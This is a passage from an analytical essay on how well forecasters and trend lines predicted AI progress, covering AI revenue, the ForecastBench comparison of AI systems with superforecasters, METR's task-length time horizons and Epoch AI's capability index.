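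| Starting value | After growth of 2 times | After growth of 3 times |
|---|---|---|
| $4.7 billion (given in the survey) | $9.4 billion | $14.1 billion |
| $6.4 billion (end of 2024) | $12.8 billion | $19.2 billion |

Even with the correct starting value of $6.4 billion and the faster growth rate, the forecast would have been only $19.2 billion, more than a third below the result, because revenue grew to about 4.8 times its starting value. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the outdated figure in the survey, and the same multiple of $6.4 billion would have been about $22 billion. If respondents reasoned in multiples, the outdated figure accounts for roughly 40% of their error and the unexpectedly fast growth for the rest. Some may also have confused annualised revenue with total revenue for the year, but only two of the 33 who explained their answers clearly did so.

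LEAP had a similar problem with the share of US working hours in which people use generative AI. Respondents saw a starting value of 2%, from an early version of a research paper. Murphy and colleagues later replaced it with 4.1% for November 2024, the midpoint of a revised range from 1.6% to 6.6%. According to Todd, most forecasters expected about 4% by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Their forecast was about double the starting value they saw, but slightly below the revised estimate for November 2024.

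A baseline calculated from the same old figure would only have reinforced the pool's error. An organiser should check the date of the latest value before calculating a no-change forecast or a trend line for a fast-growing quantity. At its 2025 growth rate, AI revenue rose by about 70% every four months, so a figure from August was badly out of date by December.

### Averaging an old trend with a new one

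Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts included some of his own. He had forecast FrontierMath scores of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. These were higher than most forecasts, but AI had already passed 32% by the end of 2025. His LiveCodeBench Pro forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was also well above the average but too low. Of the five formal forecasts he scored, three were within his stated ranges and two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

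Some forecasts of AI revenue were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion by July. In *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances exceptionally fast, the largest AI company has revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was actually about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

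Todd blames many of his early errors on forecasting halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last.

The error from such a compromise grows with time. If a quantity has doubled every seven months in the long run but every four months recently, as METR's time horizons had, the middle forecast is halfway between the two trends on a logarithmic scale.

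| Time ahead | Slow trend | Halfway forecast | Fast trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.3 times | 5.1 times | 8 times |
| Two years | 11 times | 26 times | 64 times |

The halfway forecast is too low by a factor of 1.6 after one year and 2.4 after two if the fast trend continues, and too high by the same factors if growth returns to the slow trend. In both cases, its error on a logarithmic scale is half the error from choosing the wrong trend. It was therefore a reasonable single forecast for someone who thought the two trends about equally likely.

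The halfway rule becomes a problem when safety planning depends on the single number it produces. Almost every AI forecast at the time depended on whether the faster pace would last, so a forecaster who used the rule on ten benchmarks could easily be too low on all ten. It is safer for a risk assessment to report both trends and give each a probability. A company preparing for the second year would then see a substantial chance of roughly 64-fold growth, which it could miss if it saw only a central forecast of 26-fold growth.

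By the end of 2025, Todd was giving the faster trend more weight and had begun to think about benchmark scores on the log-odds scale, and his forecasts became more accurate. He also offers a simple rule for the predictions of AI company leaders, who were mostly a little too optimistic. What they said would happen within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd found this rule by looking back over a period of fast progress, so it still needs to be tested on new predictions. His review covers selected forecasts, many about benchmarks and revenue, and the numbers in his March 2025 article were not formal forecasts.

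### Little change in the wider economy

Forecasts of little change were much more accurate for the economy as a whole. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. In early 2026, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). AI was in use at 69% of their firms, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

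This is compatible with the growth in AI revenue, because AI revenue started from so little. The three companies' $30.4 billion at the end of 2025 was about 0.1% of the US economy. A no-change forecast for a small industry can be wrong by a factor of nearly five while a no-change forecast for the whole economy is still almost right. If the industry keeps growing at that rate, the forecast for the economy will eventually fail too, and its past accuracy won't have helped anyone predict that.

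A no-change forecast can also fail for narrower parts of the labour market. LEAP asked experts what share of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies would have a year of experience or less. The share was 7% at the time of the survey, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected it to stay close to that level until 2040. But the share had been 15% in 2023, so a no-change forecast made that year would have been about double the actual share by the time of the survey. Some panelists blamed AI for the fall in junior hiring, and others blamed general economic conditions.

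The executives expected larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected AI to increase employment by 0.5%. A forecast of no change in employment lies between these two predictions, so at least one group will do no better than that forecast. The predicted effects are so small that Yotzov and colleagues may find it hard to tell from executives' own reports which forecast was closest.

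## Predicting when AI would match top forecasters

The LEAP panel also forecast when AI would outperform superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute had already published a trend line for nearly the same milestone, which allows an unusually direct comparison between the panel's forecast and a simple extrapolation.

### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench is the institute's continuing test of AI forecasting. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) describes the test's rounds of 500 yes-or-no questions, held every two weeks. All the questions are about events that have not happened yet, so models cannot have learned the answers in training. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from templates and regularly updated data. One from September 2025 asked whether riots in the Philippines would exceed their average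 over the previous year. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

The superforecasters answered only one round, in July 2024, and newer models have answered entirely different questions. The institute therefore adjusts Brier scores for difficulty. For dataset questions it fits a model in which forecaster $i$'s score on question $j$ is

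$$B_{ij}=a_i+d_j+e_{ij},$$

where $a_i$ measures the forecaster's accuracy, $d_j$ the question's difficulty and $e_{ij}$ chance. Models that answered both old and new questions connect the two sets. Suppose superforecasters beat an old model by 0.03 on the 2024 questions, and a new model beats the old one by 0.02 on later questions. The adjustment then puts the superforecasters 0.01 ahead of the new model. Each extra link in such a chain adds uncertainty.

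The institute measures the difficulty of market questions by the market's own error. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the data, gives the superforecasters' Brier score on 57 resolved market questions as 0.0830 and the market price's as 0.1003. The superforecasters' adjusted score is the difference, −0.0173, to which the institute adds a constant so that all scores are positive.

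ForecastBench also includes simple baselines. The institute compares forecasters with a constant forecast of 50%, and a reference entry called the Imputed Forecaster repeats the market price on the day forecasts are due. Copying the price requires no judgment about the question, although the price reflects the judgment of many traders.

### The October 2025 trend line

In October 2025 the best model was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with an adjusted score of 0.101. The superforecasters had 0.081, and the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. The time needed to close the gap was

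$$\frac{0.101-0.081}{0.016}=1.25\text{ years}.$$

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so this calculation gives a date of about May 2026. But Bastani and colleagues projected parity for November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

The difference is probably because GPT-4.5 was ahead of the fitted line. A line that reaches 0.081 in November 2026 and falls by 0.016 a year was at about 0.109 in February 2025, so GPT-4.5 was 0.008 better than the line, or half a year ahead. The hand calculation assumes that future models will keep that lead, while extending the fitted line assumes that they will not.

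GPT-4.5's lead came partly from copying market prices. The institute showed models these prices, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Among models that did not see prices, scores for market questions improved by 0.036 a year, compared with 0.015 on the main leaderboard. The trend line therefore reflected both progress in forecasting and the benefit of copying prices.

A January 2026 update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds), put the gap at 0.017 and again projected that it would close in November 2026. This only weakly confirmed the earlier projection, because most of the data were the same.

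### Other lines through ForecastBench scores

Different data and measures led to very different dates.

| Basis of the projection | Projected parity |
|---|---|
| Scores against training compute, early models | about May 2025 |
| Record scores to June 2025, including estimates for unresolved questions | December 2028 |
| Record scores to June 2025, resolved questions only | May 2034 |
| Difficulty-adjusted scores, October 2025 | November 2026 |

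The 2028 and 2034 dates came from the same leaderboard on the same day. Each trend line used only three record scores, and neither included the models released since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Leaving out the unresolved questions moved the date by more than five years.

The compute projection put parity with top forecasters at 6.5 × 10²⁶ training operations. xAI's Grok 3 had used about 4.6 × 10²⁶ by February 2025, and at the growth rate then, the largest models would have reached the parity level about three months later. Superforecasters were still ahead that autumn. But the 95% interval for the compute level was wide, and models would not have reached its upper end until 2028.

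### The LEAP panel's forecasts

The institute published the fifth LEAP survey in February 2026. The median forecast for when AI would beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. All three dates were at or after the end of the trend line's 95% interval.

The panelists' reasons were more mixed than the medians suggest. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes passages from the full report in which many panelists noted that AI does well on questions with plenty of data but struggles with geopolitical judgment. Others thought the test favoured AI, because the human score was fixed in 2024 while companies could keep submitting new systems until one scored well by luck. One superforecaster, however, predicted that the last part of the improvement needed to reach the target would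 be "brutally hard".

A panelist could therefore expect an early win for AI without believing that AI would be the better forecaster in practice. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in stressing this distinction, because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the distinction is sound.

### The July 2026 result

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives the leading system, from the forecasting company Cassi AI, a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as unfavourable to Cassi 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, so their case for parity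 was weaker.

The announcement came four months before the trend line's central date. The institute waits 50 days after a system's first forecasts before ranking it, so any system on the main leaderboard in mid-July had started forecasting by late May. That was about the parity date in the hand calculation from GPT-4.5.

If July 2026 counts as the date of the milestone, averaging the panel's forecasts with the trend line would have made them considerably more accurate. Measured from the middle of the forecast year, the superforecasters' median was about two years late. Averaging it equally with the trend line's date of November 2026 gives September 2027, just over one year late. For the experts, the same averaging cuts the error from four years to just over two. The trend line alone was closer than either average.

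But the panel had forecast when AI would *beat* the superforecasters, which is a higher standard than matching them. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the table posted with the institute's announcement still had the superforecasters' median in the top row. If a clear win takes until 2028, the superforecasters' forecast will have been right. The experts' and the public's forecasts look much too late by either standard.

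### Good Judgment's objections

In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had argued against earlier claims of parity because they relied on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. Four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March, but three had fallen back by mid-April as more questions resolved. On market questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of roughly 0.039, compared with 0.059 for the best AI system.

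These two objections were much weaker by July. The new claim used the main leaderboard, and Cassi's system now had a better score than the superforecasters on market questions. Dominus calculated its adjusted score as −0.0220, compared with their −0.0173. The uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely, so this is good evidence that the large gap had closed but not that Cassi was ahead.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the July announcement, also disputed what market questions test. The institute values these questions because they often require judgment about unusual events. Good Judgment noted that the institute's examples included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, which forecasters can largely answer from databases.

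Matching top forecasters on the ForecastBench questions resolved so far is still little evidence about forecasts of AI risk in the 2030s. Some ForecastBench questions run for as long as ten years, but those already resolved are mostly short-term.

Good Judgment's complaint about the human score is also reasonable. The superforecasters worked mostly alone, under time pressure and with little chance to update their answers. About eight people answered each question, but Good Judgment normally uses at least 16 and lets them work as a team. The institute acknowledged that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time and planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

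This complaint matters more for the claim that AI matches the best human forecasting than for the test of the trend line. The line forecast when AI would reach that same 2024 score, which can be checked even if the score is a poor measure of human ability.

### Copying the market price

Good Judgment also asked whether the leading systems were just repeating market prices. Dominus's analysis suggests that most systems would have done better by doing so. Of 527 entries with enough resolved market questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price on the day forecasts were due. That comparison is slightly unfair because the price in the prompt was ten days older, but 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than the older price either.

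The institute ran some of its own models on the same questions with and without the price. Dominus reports the results on the Brier Index, which converts a Brier score $B$ to $100(1-\sqrt{B})$. On this scale, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

| Forecast on market questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Models without the price | 51.5 |
| Models with the price | 68.1 |
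| The price itself, unchanged | 70.9 |

Showing these models a strong baseline made their forecasts far more accurate, but their adjustments to the baseline made it worse on average, so an organiser would have done better to use the baseline alone.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to reliably beating the price. Both beat even the newer price, which they could not have done by copying the older one. With 527 entries, a couple would probably look this good by chance, but the institute and Good Judgment had singled out these two before Dominus tested them.

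Cassi's system made its own forecast first. If this differed greatly from the market price, an AI model reviewed the forecast and could adjust it. Bastani and colleagues found that an earlier version of the system with this step scored nearly 0.01 better than one without it. This is direct evidence that a baseline can improve an already good forecast, at least when the baseline is as accurate as a market price.

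The superforecasters also saw the prices, so their small advantage suggests that they added something of their own. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a similar advantage on 16 elections, with a Brier score of 0.086 against the market's 0.101, assuming the Democrat wins the undecided race in Alaska. But about 40% of the difference comes from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and the market price implied 43%.

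### How much one success shows

By November 2026, Alexander considered AI at least as good as top human forecasters on traditional questions (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026). It was still unclear whether AI could match them on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash. Metaculus's best bots had nearly tied with its professionals as a team, but Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

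The October trend line deserves credit for being public, precise and closer to the likely date than the panel's forecast. But its 95% interval covered 25 months, so it was very unlikely to miss unless the pace of progress changed sharply. Suppose someone thought such lines were equally likely to be dependable, with 95% of outcomes inside their intervals, or poor, with only 40% inside. One outcome inside the interval should raise their confidence that the lines are dependable from 50% to about 70%.

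The systems that reached parity also differed from those used to draw the October line. The institute had tested models with basic prompts and no access to news, and it warned that better-equipped systems would probably do better. Cassi's system searched for current information and combined several models. The line may have been nearly right partly because these additions made up for slower progress in the models.

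Extending the trend in the early Metaculus bot results would have wrongly suggested that the bots would fall further behind professional forecasters. Their score against the professionals fell from −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 to −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. Continuing that trend to spring 2026 gives a score below −30, but the actual score was −1.25.

A trend line does not always add information to an expert panel's forecast. In a LEAP survey that opened in April 2026, the median expert forecast that by the end of the year AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success, up from 1.5 hours. METR's long-run trend, a doubling every seven months, also gives 3.4 hours, so averaging the two would have left the experts' forecast unchanged. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for an Anthropic model on 8 May, before the survey closed.

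## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

AI capability forecasters probably extrapolate METR's time horizon more often than any other measure. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Some models of when AI will automate AI research also use the time horizon as an input. The trend line is easy to extend, but producing it requires two rounds of statistical fitting and a decision about how far back the data should go.

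### From task times to a doubling time

Kwa and colleagues introduced METR's 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR chose task length as its measure of difficulty because AI agents often seemed to have the skills for each step but to struggle with long sequences of steps (METR's 2025 summary for general readers, published under the same title).

METR first times people with relevant expertise on its tasks. A task's length is the average time of the successful attempts, or an estimate if nobody succeeded. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) reanalysed a version with 170 tasks. These included 66 small steps in software work, a varied set of cybersecurity, programming and reasoning tasks, and machine-learning research problems of about eight hours each.

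AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}.$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes people time $t$, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which that chance is 50%), and $\beta$ measures how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 4 hours and a $\beta$ of 2/3 would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one-eighth of its 50% horizon. METR's record horizons in early 2026 had roughly that ratio, at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%.

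To find the trend, METR takes the models that set a record when they came out and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons:

$$\ln h=b_0+b_1d,$$

where $d$ is the release date. The doubling time is $\ln 2/b_1$. A doubling time of seven months means growth of about 10% a month, and one of 3.6 months means about 21%.

METR's line explained 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons, partly because the horizons rose so much, from two seconds to almost three hours, a factor of nearly 5,000. Almost any steadily rising line would explain most of such a large increase, even if its slope were badly wrong for the latest year.

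### Choosing the fitting window

METR's 2025 paper found that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) estimated doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which included more long tasks, also found faster growth among recent models, with a doubling time of about four months for models from 2024 and 2025 and about three months for those from 2025 alone. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of 3.6 months from METR's November 2026 update.

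Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. The table extends each line from there to the end of 2026, just over 13 months later.

| Models used to fit the line | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 18 hours |
| 2024 | 185 days | 22 hours |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 39 hours |
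| 2024 and 2025, version 1.1 | 4 months | 49 hours |
| 2025, version 1.1 | 3 months | 105 hours |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 63 hours |

The 63-hour forecast uses a slope from an update published in November 2026, so nobody could have made it this way at the start of that year. The other five lines were all available by the end of January, and they differ almost sixfold. Calling any one of them "the trend" involves a judgment about whether the recent speed-up will last.

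A trend fitted to a longer window includes more models, so a single unusual release affects it less, but one fitted to a shorter window adapts sooner if the pace has changed. METR's yearly records allow a small test of the two approaches, comparing a rule that repeats the previous year's growth with one that uses the average growth since 2019.

| End of March | Forecast from last year's growth | Forecast from growth since 2019 | Measured |
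|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 42 minutes | 18 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 2025 | 16 minutes | 28 minutes | about 1 hour |
| 2026 | 6.7 hours | 3.5 hours | about 12 hours |

The long window's forecast was closer in 2024 and 2025, and the short window's was closer in 2026. On average, the long window missed by a factor of 2.4 and the short one by a factor of 3.1. Three years are too few to show which is better, especially as the last measurement is so uncertain. But the errors so far suggest that a range around either line should allow for an error of a factor of two or three after one year.

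METR also warns that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. It did not re-estimate the models from before 2023 for version 1.1, so that version's growth rate for the whole period is not directly comparable with the original one.

### Cotra's January 2026 forecast

Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 implies that task length doubles every 5.8 months from Opus 4.5 onward. The 20th and 80th percentiles imply doubling times of 8.3 and 4.4 months. Cotra therefore gave less than a 20% chance to growth as fast as the four-month doubling time that METR published two weeks later for recent models.

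The estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February. By then the seven-month line had reached 6.4 hours and the 3.6-month line 8.1 hours. The estimate was above both, but its 95% interval began at 5.3 hours and included both, so the estimate alone could not show which line was right.

Cotra relied on results from individual tasks as well as the headline number. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a repost of Cotra's March article, says that METR's set had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

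By November, according to Faisal, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means roughly 40 hours, the result was already at Cotra's original 80th percentile with a month to go. In that case, the revised guess of more than 100 hours was probably too high, because growth at the 3.6-month rate would add only about 12 hours by the end of December.

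The revised guess is close to what a trend line gives when it starts from the noisy 12-hour estimate. In ten months or so, 12 hours grows to about 96 hours if the length doubles every 3.6 months, and to 35 hours if it doubles every seven months. Restarting the trend line at each new record carries the whole error of the latest measurement into the forecast.

Averaging Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours with a trend line could have improved it, depending on the period used to fit the line. The line with a four-month doubling time led to 49 hours, and the geometric mean of the two is 34 hours, which would have been more accurate. Averaging with the seven-month line would have lowered the forecast to 21 hours and made it worse.

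### The LEAP panel's forecast for 80% success

In spring 2026, the LEAP experts forecast that the longest 80% horizon by the end of the year would be 3.4 hours, the same as a trend line that starts at 1.5 hours and doubles every seven months. The superforecasters' median forecast was 3.5 hours and the public's was 3 hours. Doubling every four months from the same starting point gives 6.4 hours.

Both rates were public by then, and the panel's medians were close to the slower line. METR's May result for Anthropic's Mythos model, 3 hours 6 minutes, was already above the public's median for December. Even slow growth from that point would lead to about 6.7 hours by the end of the year. All three medians will very probably be too low, and averaging them with the four-month line in April would have made them more accurate.

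The panel's longer forecast was much further from the trend. Asked when an AI model would reach 80% success on tasks of eight hours or more, the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Starting from 1.5 hours in April 2026, the trend reaches eight hours in September 2027 if task length doubles every seven months, and in February 2027 if it doubles every four.

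The experts' two medians are consistent only if growth slows sharply. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours around the middle of 2030 means one doubling about every 34 months. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives no reason for such a slowdown. The experts may have expected one, or they may have answered the questions separately. An easy check would have been to show them the horizon that their 2030 answer implied for each year in between.

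### Too few long tasks

Most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once a model completes nearly all of the tasks in a set, its results give a lower bound on its time horizon but little evidence of an upper bound.

Version 1.1 narrowed the intervals for only a short time. Its new tasks reduced the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate, but for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, the upper end was 5.5 times the central estimate.

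METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks, but for most of them the time a human would need is an estimate. It also added open-ended tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with a rating of "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model was clearly below it. There are too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend, so the trend line mainly describes progress on work that is easy to check.

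Errors in the human times affect the level of the trend line more than its slope. An error that multiplies every horizon by about the same amount moves the line up or down without changing the doubling time. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks were harder for people than the successful attempts alone suggest.

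An error in the recorded task times that grows with task length would change the estimated doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If METR did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks. Recent models would then have longer horizons than METR reports, and the true doubling time would be shorter than estimated.

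### Whether the curve is an exponential

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that growth might be about to level off. They fitted an S-shaped curve,

$$h=\frac{\gamma}{1+e^{-(\delta_1d+\delta_2)}},$$

to the 15 record-setting models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. In this formula $\gamma$ is the ceiling, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ set the steepness and timing of the rise. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, where it has reached half its ceiling. Ge and colleagues found that this point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. The curve's average squared error was less than a tenth of that of METR's exponential.

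That comparison favours the S-curve because Ge and colleagues measured errors in units of time, while METR fits its line to logarithms. A 20% miss is 30 minutes on a 150-minute horizon and 1 minute on a 5-minute horizon. Squaring the errors makes the larger miss count 900 times as much, so a curve fitted in units of time mostly follows the last few models. The S-curve also has three adjustable numbers, while the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they judged the fit on the same data they used to make it.

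Later measurements contradict this curve. The record was about one hour in March 2025 and 2 hours 42 minutes that November, so a curve that fits the data must lie between those values in June. The curve reaches half its ceiling in June, so the ceiling could be at most about five and a half hours, or roughly a seventh of a working week. Opus 4.5 had almost reached that ceiling before the paper came out.

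Their more detailed model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for "reasoning", the training that teaches a model to work through a problem before answering. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several such curves can look exponential while new technologies keep arriving, then level off after the last one. On this view, extending METR's line assumes further breakthroughs. The model put the inflection point for reasoning at 6 June 2026 and departed from METR's exponential only after early July. The November update found no slowdown, which is evidence against the predicted timing but doesn't rule out a later plateau. Ge and colleagues say they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to replace it.

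The line could also bend upwards. Cotra points out that long projects are often collections of shorter ones, so a team can divide up a month-long project in a way that it can't usefully divide an hour of debugging. AI agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much longer projects by dividing them up and keeping good records. A colleague of Cotra's suggested measuring difficulty by the time a large team would need. If that is the better measure, horizons based on one person's working time should start to grow faster than exponentially once tasks are long enough to share out. Cotra doubts that agents can fully rely on dividing up projects, because dividing a six-month project cleanly could itself be a two-month task.

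Equal steps on METR's scale may not have been equally hard in the past either. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes humans. METR assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian fitted a curve instead and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

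This weakens the case for fitting a single line to the whole record, because part of the growth between 2023 and early 2025 took place on that flat stretch. The flat stretch doesn't explain the recent speed-up, because since early 2025 horizons have been well above 30 minutes, where each doubling is harder, and they have still grown faster.

### Epoch AI's capability scale

Combining many benchmarks is one way around the limits of a single task set. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, uses the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a steepness $a_b$, and chooses the values that best reproduce the known scores through

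$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

Suppose a model scores 90% on an old test and 10% on a new one, and both tests have a steepness of 1. The new test is then 4.4 units harder. A later model that scores 50% on the new test is 2.2 units more capable than the earlier one. It would score 98.8% on the old test, so that test alone would show a rise of less than nine points. The scale can continue past the ceiling of any one test as long as harder tests keep appearing and some models take both the old and the new ones.

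The top ECI scores began to rise roughly twice as fast in early 2024, around when METR's time horizons also began to grow faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, a test on which models work without outside tools, but that test had only a year of earlier data, too little to detect a modest change. AI companies have concentrated on programming and mathematics because computers can check the answers, which makes those subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, or training by reward, so the acceleration may be much weaker in other subjects.

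METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on confidential company information, found evidence of a further rise in the rate of progress there. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's main estimate as progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

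*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used a straight-line trend to forecast a gain of 1.65 units over three years. If the whole field sped up by the same amount, the slope would double and the forecast gain would be 3.3 units, with the interval giving a range of about 2.1 to 5.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises a more basic objection to interpreting slopes, which is that benchmarks may show which of two models is better without showing by how much. If so, whether progress has doubled in speed depends on how the scale is stretched. Fithian's result is an example of this with METR's scale. The objection is strongest against claims about how fast "intelligence" in general is improving. A trend line on the ECI still makes testable predictions about scores on particular benchmarks.

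The ECI and the time horizon are not independent, however, because they cover many of the same models and both are weighted towards work that a computer can check. An organiser who added both trend lines to a pooled forecast would count much of the same evidence twice.

### Shorter horizons in real work

Both scales could be accurate for benchmarks and still overestimate the length of tasks AI can complete in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from ECI scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For the same models at 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the internal figures at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's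 internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did.

Naam's explanation is that benchmarks need tasks with a clear pass or fail, which excludes much of the messiness of real work. This fits the results of an Epoch AI test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tried six models on tasks from the organization's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. METR had said in 2025 that models could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote assistant's.

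The size of the gap is less certain. For the most capable models on 1 September 2026, Naam's conversion from ECI scores gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's unadjusted figure of about 12 minutes, but METR did not measure that horizon. If the 80% horizon is still about an eighth of the 50% horizon, a 50% horizon of one working week implies an 80% horizon of five hours, and the gap is about 25-fold.

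Critics have also pointed out that some tasks people give an AI system may be impossible for anyone, perhaps because a file is missing or the request makes no sense. Naam responds to this in an addendum. The 80% horizon is very sensitive to impossible tasks. With the earlier $\beta$ of 2/3, it becomes 2.8 times shorter if 10% of tasks are impossible and eight times shorter if 15% are. If more than 20% are impossible, no model can reach 80% at any length. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive, becoming only 1.7 times shorter if 15% of tasks are impossible.

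OpenAI's own report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), allows a rough comparison at 50% success. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. With the same $\beta$, the October figure implies a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. One-eighth of that is about 17 minutes, close to Faisal's adjusted figure for 80%. Naam therefore seems right that horizons are far shorter in real work, perhaps 18 times shorter at 50% success.

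The same figures suggest that the horizon is growing quickly. The rise from 23% to 46% in seven months implies almost fivefold growth, or a doubling about every three months. True growth could be slower, because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to hand over and may have become better at picking suitable ones. Naam's comparison also covers different months and a different success rate. Still, the data are compatible with a real-work horizon that is much shorter than METR's but growing about as fast.

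If the gap stays at 18-fold, AI reaches a given horizon in real work a little over four doublings later. That is a delay of 15 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and 29 months if it doubles every seven. A widening gap would lengthen the delay.

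## Projections from trends in computing power

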